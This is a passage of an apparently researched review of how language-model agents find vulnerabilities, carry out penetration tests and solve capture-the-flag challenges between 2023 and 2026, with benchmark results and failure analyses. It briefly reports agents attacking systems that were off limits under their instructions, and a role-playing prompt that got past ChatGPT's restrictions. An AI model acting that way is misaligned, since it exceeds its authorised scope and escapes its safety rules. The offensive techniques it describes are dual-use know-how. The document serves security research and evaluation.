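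The researchers gave the agent, which ran on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro model, a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related problems that the developers might have missed. They thought this suited language models better than an open-ended search. The agent could browse the code and run the program in a debugger. Its first test failed because it needed a component that wasn't installed, so the agent looked through the code for an alternative and eventually made the program crash. The flaw it found was only loosely related to the change it had been given. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw the same day, before it reached an official release.

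This design eased both problems that OpenAI had blamed in 2023. The agent could look up the code it needed instead of fitting the whole program into its context window. It also ran its tests, which would not have produced a crash if the agent had imagined the flaw.

Google Project Zero then tried to find the same flaw with a fuzzer and failed after 150 hours of processor time. This direct comparison with an existing tool was limited, because regular fuzzing had missed the flaw partly because the usual set-ups left out the affected component or used an older version of it, and Google's fuzzer was not well suited to database queries. The team thought that a fuzzer built for a specific target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. So in late 2024 they still thought that OpenAI's claim held in general, although they had found the best counterexample to it.

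In July 2025 Google announced that Big Sleep had found another flaw in SQLite, listed in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities as CVE-2025-6965 (The Hacker News, 2025). According to Google Cloud, only attackers knew about the flaw, and they were about to use it. Because Google's threat intelligence staff contributed to the search and attackers had already found the flaw, the case is better evidence that AI could help defenders in practice than that it could outperform other methods.

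### Thousands of reports in 2026

The evidence became much stronger in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without catching it. Anthropic said the model had needed no human steering to find nearly all of the flaws that the company described in detail, and that it had written exploits for many of them.

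SecureWorld's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos Autonomously Discovers, Exploits Zero-Days* described a simple set-up with an isolated computing environment, an agent running the model and a one-paragraph prompt.

The FFmpeg example shows that the model could find flaws that other methods had missed, but not that it would have found everything those methods had found. Developers have already fixed most of what their automated tools found, so almost any flaw left in a well-tested program is one that those tools missed. Companies checking their own code added to the evidence. In a May update, Anthropic reported that Mozilla had fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, found 2,000 bugs, and its staff considered the rate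 of false alarms better than that of human testers.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for open-source software on a dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied the May figures to a security mailing list, so readers can follow the growth in the totals.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to the software's maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
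| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The low number of patches led some outsiders to doubt the claims. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, welcomed the discoveries but thought there was "something fishy about the data" and objected to Anthropic's refusal to release details. Five months after the launch, VulnCheck (2026), a security company, counted 26,153 claimed findings. Only 2,736 of them had reached Anthropic's public ledger, and 202 had been fixed.

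Anthropic says this is because people can't check and repair the flaws as fast as its models find them. Some maintainers had asked it to slow down. Anthropic also publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding in the ledger, so others can check the details against it once they become public. By November the dashboard linked many findings to named flaws in programs such as OpenSSL, PostgreSQL and the Linux kernel. That partly answers Schneier's objection, though most of the details remain private.

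Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 candidate findings by then and judged 94.2% of them real. That rate may not apply to the rest, because Anthropic sends the findings it considers most serious for review first. The 94.2% also includes flaws that someone had already reported or that maintainers may never fix. The models were less reliable about severity. In the May update, reviewers had confirmed 1,587 of 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, but agreed with that rating for only 1,094. Of the 5,087 reports sent by November, 3,225 went to maintainers without an independent check.

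Anthropic considers patches a more reliable measure than the firms' verdicts. Even if only the 629 patched flaws count, the projects' existing tools and reviewers had left hundreds of problems in place. That is enough to conclude that OpenAI's 2023 claim no longer holds for the best models. The claim stopped being true sometime between Big Sleep's first find in October 2024 and the spring of 2026. The published record can't date the change more closely because these totals don't come from tests that gave a model and a modern fuzzer the same code and budget.

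How much attackers gain from this ability depends on whether they can use such a model before users install a fix. Serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took an average of two weeks to patch, and users then had to install the update. Anthropic withheld the model from general release in April. By October, security professionals who qualified could use the company's most capable models with fewer blocks on cyber work, through three levels of access.

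## Early penetration-testing assistants

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was poor at building exploits but gave no counts. In the summer of 2023, two academic groups began to provide numbers by testing whether language models could break into practice computers. Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, of TU Wien in Austria, connected GPT-3.5 directly to a vulnerable machine in July. In August, a group led by Gelei Deng at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published PentestGPT, an assistant that tells a human tester what to do next. Both groups found that the models could handle many single steps of a penetration test but had trouble completing tests that required a long series of them.

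### GPT-3.5 as a sparring partner

Happe and Cito had interviewed professional testers who wanted sparring partners, colleagues who could suggest something else to try when a test stalled. In *Getting pwn'd by AI* (2023), Happe and Cito tried language models in that role, first for planning and then for hacking.

To test planning, Happe and Cito asked AgentGPT, an early agent program, how to take over a company network that runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing users and computers. It listed attacks that penetration testers commonly use. They also had Auto-GPT plan a test of a real company, with the company's approval. Auto-GPT proposed the usual steps and found staff email addresses on the company's website, but it declined to scan the network or send phishing messages. Happe and Cito thought both plans realistic, and Happe had more than ten years' experience of penetration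 testing. They did not try the plans out, so it is not known whether the plans would have helped a tester get further.

For their second experiment, Happe and Cito wrote a short program that ran GPT-3.5 as an agent in a loop with a deliberately vulnerable virtual machine (a computer simulated in software). The program prompted the model to imagine being an ordinary user who wanted to become root, the administrator with full control of a Linux computer. The agent routinely gained root, which Happe and Cito found "eerie" to watch. It usually did so by listing the programs that the user could run with an administrator's rights and then misusing one of them.

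The attack routes that worked were short. GPT-3.5 also searched for another kind of program that attackers can misuse and found some, but did not exploit them. Happe and Cito attributed this to weak multi-step planning in either the model or their own script. Results varied between runs, and in some the model focused on one part of the machine, so the pair had to repeat the script tens of times before they saw a stable pattern. The script's memory was also crude, because it pasted earlier output into the prompt until the prompt reached a limit of about 4,000 tokens.

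In one run, GPT-3.5 suggested downloading linPEAS, a free script that lists possible weak points on a Linux machine, but gave an invalid web address. Happe and Cito noted that such scripts give more consistent results than a model because they work through a fixed list of checks. They did not compare the two, though linPEAS would have made a good baseline.

### Privilege escalation against human testers

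Privilege escalation means moving from an ordinary account to an administrator's. Happe, Kaplan and Cito (2023) tested language models on this step in *LLMs as Hackers*, replacing the single practice machine with several, each containing one known type of vulnerability. They also added a comparison with professional penetration testers. They first published the study in October 2023 and later revised it with newer models, so its final results describe a slightly later period than its date suggests.

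GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, exploited between 33% and 83% of the vulnerabilities, depending on the set-up. GPT-3.5-Turbo exploited 16% to 50%, and Meta's Llama 3 exploited 0% to 33%. The professionals exploited 75%.

The ranges are wide because the amount of help varied. GPT-4-Turbo scored between 33% and 66% without guidance, and between 66% and 83% with high-level guidance. Having the model reflect on its results and keep track of what it had learned raised its unguided score from 33% to 66%. The model outscored the professionals only with guidance, but its best unguided score was not far below theirs.

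GPT-4-Turbo's privilege-escalation results are harder to reconcile with the low-uplift view than most findings from the period, because the model both searched for the weakness and exploited it. Scripts such as linPEAS find possible weaknesses but usually leave a person to work out which ones matter and exploit them. Metasploit once had a module that attempted exploitation automatically, but the project deprecated it in 2011, partly because it damaged systems. However, privilege escalation is only one stage of an intrusion, and each test machine had a single planted flaw. The models also had trouble with exploits that took several steps, especially when the timing of the steps mattered.

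### The PentestGPT benchmark

In *PENTESTGPT*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave the models a longer task, breaking into a machine from outside and taking full control of it. They chose 13 practice machines from Hack The Box and VulnHub, two services used for penetration-testing training. Working from the standard solutions, they divided the route through each machine into small steps, such as scanning for open services or cracking a password. This produced 182 sub-tasks and let them give credit for partial progress. Three certified penetration testers, some of whom co-wrote the paper, checked the difficulty ratings and attempted the machines themselves.

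Deng and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard through their ordinary chat services, so the models had no direct access to the machines. The model suggested an action, a human tester carried it out and reported the result, and they repeated this until they solved the machine or got stuck. The tester had to follow the model's instructions precisely, without adding any expert knowledge.

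In practice the testers also described images in words, because the models could read only text, and corrected commands that were wrong only because a tool had changed since an earlier version. Deng and colleagues told the models not to use automated vulnerability scanners, to measure what the models could do without them.

Each model attempted each machine five times, which made 195 trials. A machine or sub-task counted as completed if a single trial succeeded.

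| Model | Easy machines (7, with 77 sub-tasks) | Medium machines (4, with 71) | Hard machines (2, with 34) | All machines (13, with 182) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1 machine, 24 sub-tasks | 0 and 13 | 0 and 5 | 1 and 42 |
| Bard | 2 machines, 29 sub-tasks | 0 and 16 | 0 and 5 | 2 and 50 |
| GPT-4 | 4 machines, 52 sub-tasks | 1 and 27 | 0 and 8 | 5 and 87 |

These figures come from an earlier version of the paper. In the current version, GPT-4 completed 95 sub-tasks instead of 87, which matters for the headline claims below.

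All three models completed all nine port scans, which are routine checks for services that accept connections on a machine. GPT-4 completed 8 of the 18 sub-tasks that involved exploring a website. It completed only 5 of the 18 that involved analysing code, although Deng and colleagues list code analysis among the models' strengths.

No model finished a hard machine. The hard machines contained decoy services that looked vulnerable but led nowhere, and one had a database flaw that the standard automated tool could not exploit, so a tester had to design the attack by hand.

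### Why the attempts failed

Deng and colleagues went through the trials and sorted the causes of failure by hand.

| Cause of failure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Bard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost the context of the session | 25 | 18 | 31 | 74 |
| Gave a false command | 23 | 12 | 20 | 55 |
| Reached a deadlock | 19 | 10 | 16 | 45 |
| Misread the output of a scan | 13 | 9 | 18 | 40 |
| Misread source code | 16 | 11 | 10 | 37 |
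| Could not build a working exploit | 11 | 15 | 8 | 34 |

The failure counts add up to 285, far more than the number of trials, so many trials must have had several causes of failure. The most common cause was lost context, a serious handicap in penetration testing, which often depends on combining two minor weaknesses in different services.

An experienced tester usually surveys the whole machine before choosing what to examine closely. The models also tended to stay on the service they had looked at last, trying everything they could before moving to the next. By then they had often lost track of what they knew about the others. Their most common unnecessary proposal was guessing passwords by brute force, which they made 235 times.

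GPT-4 had fewer failures than GPT-3.5 in every category except building a working exploit, where it failed 15 times, against 11 for GPT-3.5 and 8 for Bard. It got further, so it had more chances to fail at that stage, and the higher count probably doesn't mean it was worse at exploits. The count is consistent with OpenAI's finding from the spring that exploit-building was a weak point.

### Three modules and a task tree

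PentestGPT was an attempt to fix the memory problem by imitating a team of human testers. It divided the work among three modules, each with its own conversation with the language model:

- The reasoning module acts as the lead tester. It keeps a record of the whole test and chooses the next task.
- The generation module acts as a junior tester. It starts a fresh conversation for each task, expands the task into steps, and turns the steps into commands or instructions for the person at the keyboard.
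- The parsing module shortens long material, such as the output of a scan or the text of a web page, before the other modules see it.

The reasoning module keeps its record as a "task tree", a nested to-do list in ordinary language. A simplified one might look like this:

1. Find out which services are running (done): a file server and a website
2. Examine the file server
   - Log in without a password (worked)
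   - Upload a harmless test file (worked)
3. Examine the website (in progress)
   - List its pages (to do)
   - Check whether it shows the same files as the file server (to do)

After each result, the model updates the tree. PentestGPT checks that only the lowest-level entries have changed, because one result shouldn't change the whole plan. If the model has altered something higher up, PentestGPT sends the tree back for correction. The model then lists the open tasks and passes the one it judges most likely to lead to a successful break-in to the generation module. The human tester can also question the reasoning module or tell it to revise the tree.

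Deng and colleagues illustrated the benefit of PentestGPT's task tree with a VulnHub machine called Hackable II, which had a file server and a website. GPT-4 alone found that it could upload files to the server, but it never connected this with the website. With the task tree, PentestGPT moved back and forth between the two, found that they held the same files, and used this to get in.

The researchers also removed PentestGPT's modules one at a time. Every reduced version did worse than the full one, but removing the parsing module made only a marginal difference because most outputs fit in the 32,000-token window of the version of GPT-4 they used. The full system still had some weaknesses. It always tried to guess the password for remote login, and it could collect a list of names from a website without using them as the basis for its guesses.

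### The size of the improvement

According to the paper's abstract, PentestGPT increased task completion by 228.6% compared with GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 completed 42 sub-tasks, so this implies a total of 138 for PentestGPT. But PentestGPT reached that total with GPT-4, so the comparison changes both the model and the scaffold. Switching from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in an ordinary chat accounts for 45 of the 96 additional sub-tasks, and adding PentestGPT accounts for the other 51.

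The paper's introduction gives a fairer comparison, a 58.6% rise over GPT-4 alone. That figure is correct if GPT-4 completed 87 sub-tasks. The current version lists 95, however, and the rise from 95 to 138 is only 45%, so Deng and colleagues seem to have revised the table without recalculating the percentage.

In the paper's results, most of the gain came on medium machines, where PentestGPT with GPT-4 completed 57 sub-tasks, compared with 27 for GPT-4 alone. That difference accounts for 30 of the 51 extra sub-tasks by the earlier count. PentestGPT with GPT-4 finished 8 of the 13 machines (six easy, two medium and no hard ones), while GPT-4 alone finished 5. With GPT-3.5, PentestGPT finished two machines instead of one. Better record-keeping helped the models use what they knew but couldn't supply knowledge they lacked.

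Some of what the models knew may have come from published solutions to these machines. Deng and colleagues tried to rule this out by asking the models whether they recognised the machines, and by choosing ones launched after 2021. The first check is weak, since a model can reproduce a solution without recognising the machine's name. Their worked example of PentestGPT doesn't meet the second criterion, because it uses Carrier, a Hack The Box machine for which they cite a forum thread from September 2018.

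### Recent machines and a past contest

Deng and colleagues also tried PentestGPT on ten machines from Hack The Box's current list, five easy and five of intermediate difficulty. Their introduction reports that it completed four of the ten for a total of $131.50 in OpenAI fees, but a later section reports five, four easy and one medium, at an average of $21.90 per target. That average matches neither count, because it is the total divided by six. Either way, PentestGPT solved about half of a small set of fairly easy machines at low cost, with up to five attempts at each.

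Deng and colleagues also tested PentestGPT on picoMini, a capture-the-flag contest run by Carnegie Mellon University and a team called redpwn. PentestGPT solved 9 of the 21 challenges and scored 1,400 points, which would have placed it 24th of 248 teams. They ran the test after the contest, on challenges left open for practice, and compared the score with the original results. Solutions might have been online by then, and a contest for people learning security is a much easier test than a company's network.

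### What expert operators reveal about uplift

None of these studies compared people working with a model to people working without one. Deng and colleagues could have run such a comparison, since they had certified testers attempt the machines too, but they used the testers' solutions to define the sub-tasks. They didn't report how long the testers took, so their results can't show whether GPT-4 would have saved an expert time.

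In some ways the study's design underestimates how much the model might help an expert. The most common cause of failure was that the model forgot something the tester had already seen. A tester free to use their own judgment could have reminded the model, or ignored it and carried on, but the study's rules did not allow this.

The design may overestimate how much a model helps a beginner. A certified tester knows how to run an unfamiliar tool, which parts of a web page are worth describing, and whether an error comes from the model or from an outdated command. Beginners lack this knowledge, and false commands were the second most common cause of failure. Happe and Cito thought a model might be useful in training beginners, citing research in which low-skilled workers gained most from AI, but their experiments included no beginners.

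In the loop that Happe and Cito built, the model ran its own commands without a human operator, so the results show more clearly what it could do alone. GPT-4-Turbo's unaided success rate of up to 66% suggests a substantial gain for an attacker who was already inside a Linux machine but didn't know how to become its administrator. The size of that gain depends on what the same attacker could have achieved with linPEAS and an online guide, which the comparison with professionals doesn't measure.

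### Capability without reliability

*On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (Happe and Cito, 2025) explains the models' success by arguing that much of a tester's daily work is pattern matching. A tester sees a version number or an error message, recalls a weakness that goes with it, and tries the matching attack. This is easier because company networks resemble one another. The paper cites an industry figure that more than 90% of the thousand largest global companies use Active Directory. Training data also contains many step-by-step solutions to practice machines, written in much the same form as an agent's record of commands and results.

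Happe also gave a reason why hallucination did less harm here than in other software work. Testers constantly form and check guesses about a system, and a wrong guess from a model usually results in just one failed command. This applies to an automated loop that runs the model's commands and returns the results to it, but it applied much less to GPT-4 in a chat window, where the false commands in Deng and colleagues' trials used up a person's time and the model's limited memory.

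The models were still unreliable. The same agent found different weaknesses in the same test network from one run to the next. The review mentions the researcher Sean Heelan, who ran OpenAI's o3 model 100 times on part of the Linux kernel's code and got a correct description of a previously unknown flaw in 8 of the runs. That rate may be enough for a patient attacker who can pay for repeated runs, but not for a tester who has to assure a company that its network is sound. Repeated attempts on a live network also raise the chance that defenders will notice.

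Happe was also worried by his own experiments on an Active Directory network. He and his colleagues told the models to attack only the laboratory's machines, but some attacked systems that were off limits under the instructions.

### The same 13 machines in 2026

Several of PentestGPT's creators later compared the original design with newer ones. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran five existing systems with newer models. Their tests included the 13 machines from 2023. They also built a successor, PentestGPT v2.

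| Test | System and model | Machines completed, of 13 |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 in a chat window | 5 |
| 2023 | PentestGPT with GPT-4 | 8 |
| 2026 | Original PentestGPT with GPT-4o | 5 |
| 2026 | Original PentestGPT with GPT-5 | 7 |
| 2026 | Original PentestGPT with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode | 8 |
| 2026 | PentestGPT v2 with GPT-5.2 in its reasoning mode | 12 |

GPT-4o's result in the third row is surprising because the older GPT-4 finished eight machines with the same design. The researchers allowed three attempts in 2026 instead of five, which would lower the count somewhat. The human operators may also have contributed more in 2023 than the rules intended, since Happe and colleagues say they had limited freedom to correct the model's commands. Either way, the original count of eight seems a little high.

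In the 2026 paper, Deng and colleagues describe the designs of that period, including their own method in PentestGPT of summarising long outputs, as workarounds for the short context windows and limited security knowledge of 2023 models. Their evidence comes from five systems' results on XBOW, a set of 104 web-security challenges. The systems completed between 27% and 39% of the challenges with GPT-4o and between 40% and 49% with GPT-5, so the weakest system with GPT-5 narrowly beat the strongest with GPT-4o.

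The researchers also developed a new account of why agents fail, based on records of 200 unsuccessful attempts. In 42% of these attempts, the agent had the right idea but lacked a tool, got a command wrong or misread the output. Better engineering fixes many of these problems. When the researchers added missing tool instructions to the original PentestGPT, its score on XBOW rose from 27% to 38%.

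The other 58% were failures to manage a long task. Agents forgot passwords they had found, committed too early to one route, or kept exploring without attacking. These problems dominated on a simulated company network where an attack needed five to ten linked steps. They closely resemble the failures of 2023, even though context windows had become many times larger.

Deng and colleagues traced them to a single cause, that agents can't tell how hard a route will be while they are on it. PentestGPT v2 therefore calculates a difficulty score for each route:

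Difficulty = 0.3 × H + 0.3 × (1 − E) + 0.2 × C + 0.2 × (1 − S)

H is the estimated number of steps remaining, scaled from 0 to 1 against the other open routes. E is the strength of the evidence for the route, C is the share of the context window already in use, and S is the success rate on the route so far. A route that looks long (H = 0.9) and has weak evidence (E = 0.3), with the window 40% full and a success rate of 0.2, scores 0.27 + 0.21 + 0.08 + 0.16 = 0.72. The agent gathers more information if the score is above 0.6 and attempts the exploit if it is below 0.3. In between, the language model decides. The agent abandons a route if its score stays above 0.8 after at least three attempts.

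With this score, better tools and a separate memory, PentestGPT v2 completed up to 91% of the XBOW challenges, compared with 61% for the best older system using comparable models. On the simulated company network, it took over four of the five computers, while the older systems took over two at most. The researchers were testing their own system, so independent tests would carry more weight. They still considered fully autonomous penetration testing distant, and listed new kinds of exploit, deceptive defences and campaigns lasting several weeks as beyond current models. They published this in February 2026, two months before Anthropic's results with Mythos Preview undercut the claim about new kinds of exploit.

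Research in this area has grown quickly. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026), by He, Dong and colleagues, including Gelei Deng, covers 81 papers, 2 from 2023 and 29 from the first half of 2026. It traces the designs from text-only assistants to agents with tools, then teams of agents, and finally models trained by trial and error on hacking exercises, where they are rewarded for capturing the flag. These models no longer depend on human examples and can find strategies that nobody has written down.

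He and colleagues warn that published scores have become harder to trust because the same kinds of exercise are now used for both training and testing. Most benchmarks also record only whether an agent succeeded, which doesn't separate skill from familiarity with the test. One benchmark in their survey, CTFusion, detected 71 cases in which models had memorised answers, and success fell by 29% after its creators removed them. This is a reason for caution about PentestGPT v2's twelve machines. Its creators kept published solutions out of the material they gave the agent, but they had no control over the underlying models' training data, and people had been writing about those 13 machines for years.

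## The first capture-the-flag tests of ChatGPT and GPT-4

The PentestGPT trials needed a skilled tester at the keyboard for every attempt. Capture-the-flag challenges are easier to use as tests because most are small and a computer can check the answer. Between July 2023 and early 2024, three research groups gave such challenges to ChatGPT, GPT-4 and their competitors. The models solved many of the easy ones but had trouble when a solution took several steps that depended on one another. In December 2024, a fourth group solved almost all the challenges in one of these test sets.

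### How a contest becomes a benchmark

In one easy challenge from picoCTF, a contest and practice site for school students, players get the text `cvpbPGS{guvf_vf_pelcgb!}` and are asked whether they have heard of "rot13". ROT13 replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet. Because the alphabet has 26 letters, applying it a second time restores the original. Here c becomes p, v becomes i, and the whole line becomes `picoCTF{this_is_crypto!}`, which is the flag. A solution posted on CTFtime as *Crypto Warmup 2* lists the challenge as easy cryptography, worth 75 points.

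To use a capture-the-flag challenge as a test item, a researcher stores the question, any accompanying files, and the flag. Marking is then automatic, but it checks only the flag, so a model can score zero for one wrong letter despite using the right method, or get full marks by guessing. Some later benchmarks give credit for partial progress. *Cybench* (2024), which has 40 tasks from four competitions, can split a task into smaller questions, each with its own answer.

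Most contests sort their challenges into similar categories: cryptography, reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does), binary exploitation (taking control of a program through its flaws), web security, forensics (recovering hidden data from files) and a mixed category for everything else. Organisers assign more points to harder challenges. In some contests, a challenge loses value as more teams solve it, so its final value reflects how hard the teams found it.

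The number of attempts also affects the score. If a model has a probability p of solving a challenge in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in k attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a challenge one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Benchmark scores are therefore hard to compare unless the testers allowed the same number of attempts.

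Contamination is harder to correct for. Players publish their solutions, called write-ups, on the web, so language models may have been trained on them. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 10,000 write-ups from CTFtime alone, covering contests from the previous five years, for *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges*. Having seen the solution to the ROT13 challenge would hardly matter, since the method is common knowledge. But on a harder challenge, a model that remembers the write-up can skip the investigation the challenge was supposed to test.

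### ChatGPT with a person choosing the questions

The earliest of the three studies came from researchers in Singapore who worried that students would use chatbots to cheat on CTF assignments. *Using Large Language Models for Cybersecurity Capture-The-Flag Challenges and Certification Questions* (Tann, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tested the free versions of ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5), Google's Bard and Microsoft's Bing on seven challenges in July 2023. A person typed the questions, ran the suggested commands and pasted back the results. ChatGPT solved six of the seven, Bard two and Bing one.

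The person using ChatGPT did much of the work behind its six solved challenges, a total that looks impressive next to later results. One challenge required breaking into a web server through Shellshock, a flaw made public in 2014. The person first asked ChatGPT how to use a scanner that the challenge had suggested. ChatGPT picked two known flaws out of the scanner's output, and the person then asked for a command that would use one of them to find the right file. ChatGPT supplied the commands and read the scan correctly, but the person decided what to ask and in what order. Tann and colleagues said they made no assumptions about the user's knowledge, but a beginner might not have thought to ask for the command that found the file.

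The comparison between chatbots is also uneven. As printed in the paper, the last question to Bard and Bing gave the flaw's catalogue number with the wrong year and didn't mention the file. Bard replied that it could not answer. Bing refused on safety grounds, so its score partly reflects Microsoft's safety rules. ChatGPT sometimes refused too, but a role-playing prompt got around its restrictions.

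The same researchers gave ChatGPT 238 questions from test banks for five Cisco networking certificates. It scored between 45% and 83% on factual multiple-choice questions, depending on the certificate, and between 25% and 63% on conceptual ones. It did about as well on the expert-level certificate as on the entry-level one, so how hard an exam is for people poorly predicted how hard it was for the model. The questions came from a public website, so ChatGPT's training data probably included some of them.

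### GPT-4 on school-level tasks

*Language Agents as Hackers*, a workshop paper from late 2023 by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, introduced InterCode-CTF, a set of 100 picoCTF challenges that a model attempts without human help. Two of the researchers, who had some CTF experience, solved and rebuilt all 100 in six hours, averaging 3.5 minutes per challenge and taking up to 15 minutes on the difficult ones. The test was therefore easy by professional standards.

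GPT-4 worked in an isolated Linux environment. It had ten turns to submit the flag, and in each turn it issued one command or piece of Python code and received the output. The environment came from *InterCode* (2023), a framework for testing models on programming tasks. *InterCode* argued that CTF challenges need this kind of loop because neither people nor models can usually solve one in a single step. Yang's group also tried GPT-3.5 and two open models, but these could not keep to the required format.

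GPT-4 solved 40 of the 100 challenges. It solved the most in general skills, such as searching through files, with 20 of 33. It solved 7 of 15 in forensics, 7 of 27 in reverse engineering, 4 of 19 in cryptography, both web challenges, and none of the four in binary exploitation.

All of GPT-4's successes came within the first four of its ten turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat it with small changes. In one challenge, a program would reveal the flag to anyone who entered the right password, which was written in the program's code. GPT-4 found the password with its second command but ran the program incorrectly, got the password back as output, and submitted that as the flag. After the rejection, it repeated nearly the same steps until it ran out of turns. A person with little training could have finished the challenge by starting the program and typing in the password.

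One of the 40 successes should probably not count. Yang and colleagues presented the task as a success for GPT-4, but it was also one of three solved examples in the prompt, which included its flag. They concluded that models had basic security knowledge but could not carry out tasks with many steps "out-of-the-box". That qualification matters because they tested only one simple set-up.

### GPT-4 against human teams

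In February 2024, researchers at New York University published *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a harder test based on the university's own 2023 contest, CSAW. They gave GPT-4 a Linux environment with a debugger, a decompiler (which turns a compiled program back into readable code) and a tool that checked whether a flag was correct. They ran each challenge ten times, allowing the model up to 30 rounds each time.

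Without human help, GPT-4 solved 12 of the 26 challenges at least once. GPT-3.5 solved six, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral, solved five. The table compares GPT-4's results by category with those from InterCode-CTF, although the first column counts challenges and the second counts attempts.

| Category | InterCode-CTF, challenges solved | CSAW, successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
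| Cryptography | 4 of 19 | 0% |
| Reverse engineering | 7 of 27 | 53% |
| Binary exploitation | 0 of 4 | 37% |
| Web | 2 of 2 | 16% |
| Forensics | 7 of 15 | not reported |
| General or mixed | 20 of 33 | 40% |

Cryptography results were poor in both tests. The CSAW cryptography problems required real mathematics, such as finding a pattern in supposedly random numbers. Reverse engineering results were much better at CSAW, partly because some of the challenges were very simple. In one, the flag was stored as plain text inside the compiled program, and GPT-4 decompiled the program and found the flag in 22 seconds.

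Shao and colleagues then compared the models' scores with those of the 1,176 teams in the original qualifying round. GPT-4's 1,319 points would have put it in 135th place, ahead of 88.5% of the teams. GPT-3.5 would have come 588th. These results fit poorly with the view that models could do little.

GPT-4's ranking makes it look stronger than it was, though. Half the teams scored 225 points or fewer, so a modest score was enough to beat most of them. The leading team scored 5,967. The researchers had also removed challenges that didn't suit the models, including nine on responding to security incidents. GPT-4 solved almost half of the remaining challenges but earned only about a fifth of the available points, because it mostly solved challenges that many people had also solved, which were worth less. Given its total score, however, at least two of the twelve challenges it solved must have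 been worth 186 points or more.

### What the human helpers added

The New York researchers had also held a contest in November 2023 in which eight student teams tried to solve the same challenges by prompting a language model. The students could search the web and use other tools, but the solution had to come from the model. All eight teams chose ChatGPT. Each team solved between 2 and 12 challenges, with an average of about six, and the best team's total equalled GPT-4's later automated result.

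The students still solved some challenges that the automated system failed, even though they worked under contest conditions and it had ten runs at each challenge. Three of the teams solved cryptography challenges, one of them three out of four, whereas GPT-4 alone solved none in 40 runs. Often the students' help was a single instruction. In one challenge, a list of numbers formed a QR code when drawn as black and white squares, and both teams that solved it had told ChatGPT to make the image. DeepSeek Coder, an open Chinese model, solved a cryptography challenge after the researchers asked it to produce an image with its code.

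The average benefit of human feedback is less clear. In a further test on 21 challenges, ChatGPT solved 11, DeepSeek Coder seven, Claude six and Bard two. Shao and colleagues discussed these results under human-guided work but also called them fully automated, so the results can't be used to compare performance with and without human feedback. The conclusion that human feedback greatly reduces failures rests mainly on individual cases.

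The causes of failure suggest where a person would help. In its failed automated runs, GPT-4 returned no solution or gave up 37% of the time, submitted a wrong flag 29% of the time and misused the command line 25% of the time. An experienced user could quickly fix many command errors, but a user who doesn't understand the challenge can do less about an empty answer. The researchers observed that people with security knowledge got more out of ChatGPT.

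### The rerun of InterCode-CTF

A team at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, suspected that the early tests had missed much of what the models could do. For *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), they reran 85 of the 100 InterCode-CTF challenges. They left out the other 15, mostly because these depended on websites or servers that no longer worked.

The new agent improved on the original design. It wrote down its reasoning before each command, made a plan partway through, and could see its full history. It had 30 turns instead of ten and more security tools, and OpenAI's software forced its replies into the correct format. The models were the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the newer GPT-4o, the smaller GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering.

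| Model issuing the commands | Set-up | Attempts per challenge | Solved, of 85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Original | 1 | 40 |
| GPT-4 | Original | 10 | 53 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 1 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | Original | 10 | 43 |
| o1-preview | Original | 1 | 49 |
| GPT-4o mini | Improved, with plans from o1-preview | 5 | 71 |
| GPT-4o | Improved, with its own plans | 5 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | Improved, with plans from o1-preview | 5 | 81 |

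The best agent solved 95% of the challenges. Most of the gain whose cause the experiment can isolate came from elicitation. Better elicitation alone raised GPT-4o's total from 26 solved challenges to 79, and having o1-preview write the plans added only two more. Changing the model in the original set-up had a smaller and less consistent effect. The agent solved nine more challenges with o1-preview than with GPT-4, but fourteen fewer with GPT-4o.

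GPT-4 was not tested in the improved set-up. Ten attempts raised its score from 40 to 53, so the 2023 result clearly understated what it could do. With the new tools and prompts it might have gone much higher, as even GPT-4o mini reached 71. But newer models may have been better at using the improvements. For example, the agent solved eight fewer challenges without the enforced reply format, a feature OpenAI offered with GPT-4o.

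Turtayev and colleagues contrasted their result with the 24 of 81 challenges that Google DeepMind had reported for its Gemini 1.0 model in March 2024, and argued that earlier studies had underestimated the models' abilities. Ji's group found a similar split between gains from improving the agent and gains from changing the model. Letting their agent look up relevant write-ups and giving it better interactive tools raised the number of InterCode-CTF challenges solved from 39 to 73 of 100, and switching to OpenAI's o1 model added another 11. They also found that models did well on multiple-choice questions about CTF techniques but poorly when they had to say which technique suited a given situation. This may explain why prompts and tools helped so much, since the models often already had the knowledge.

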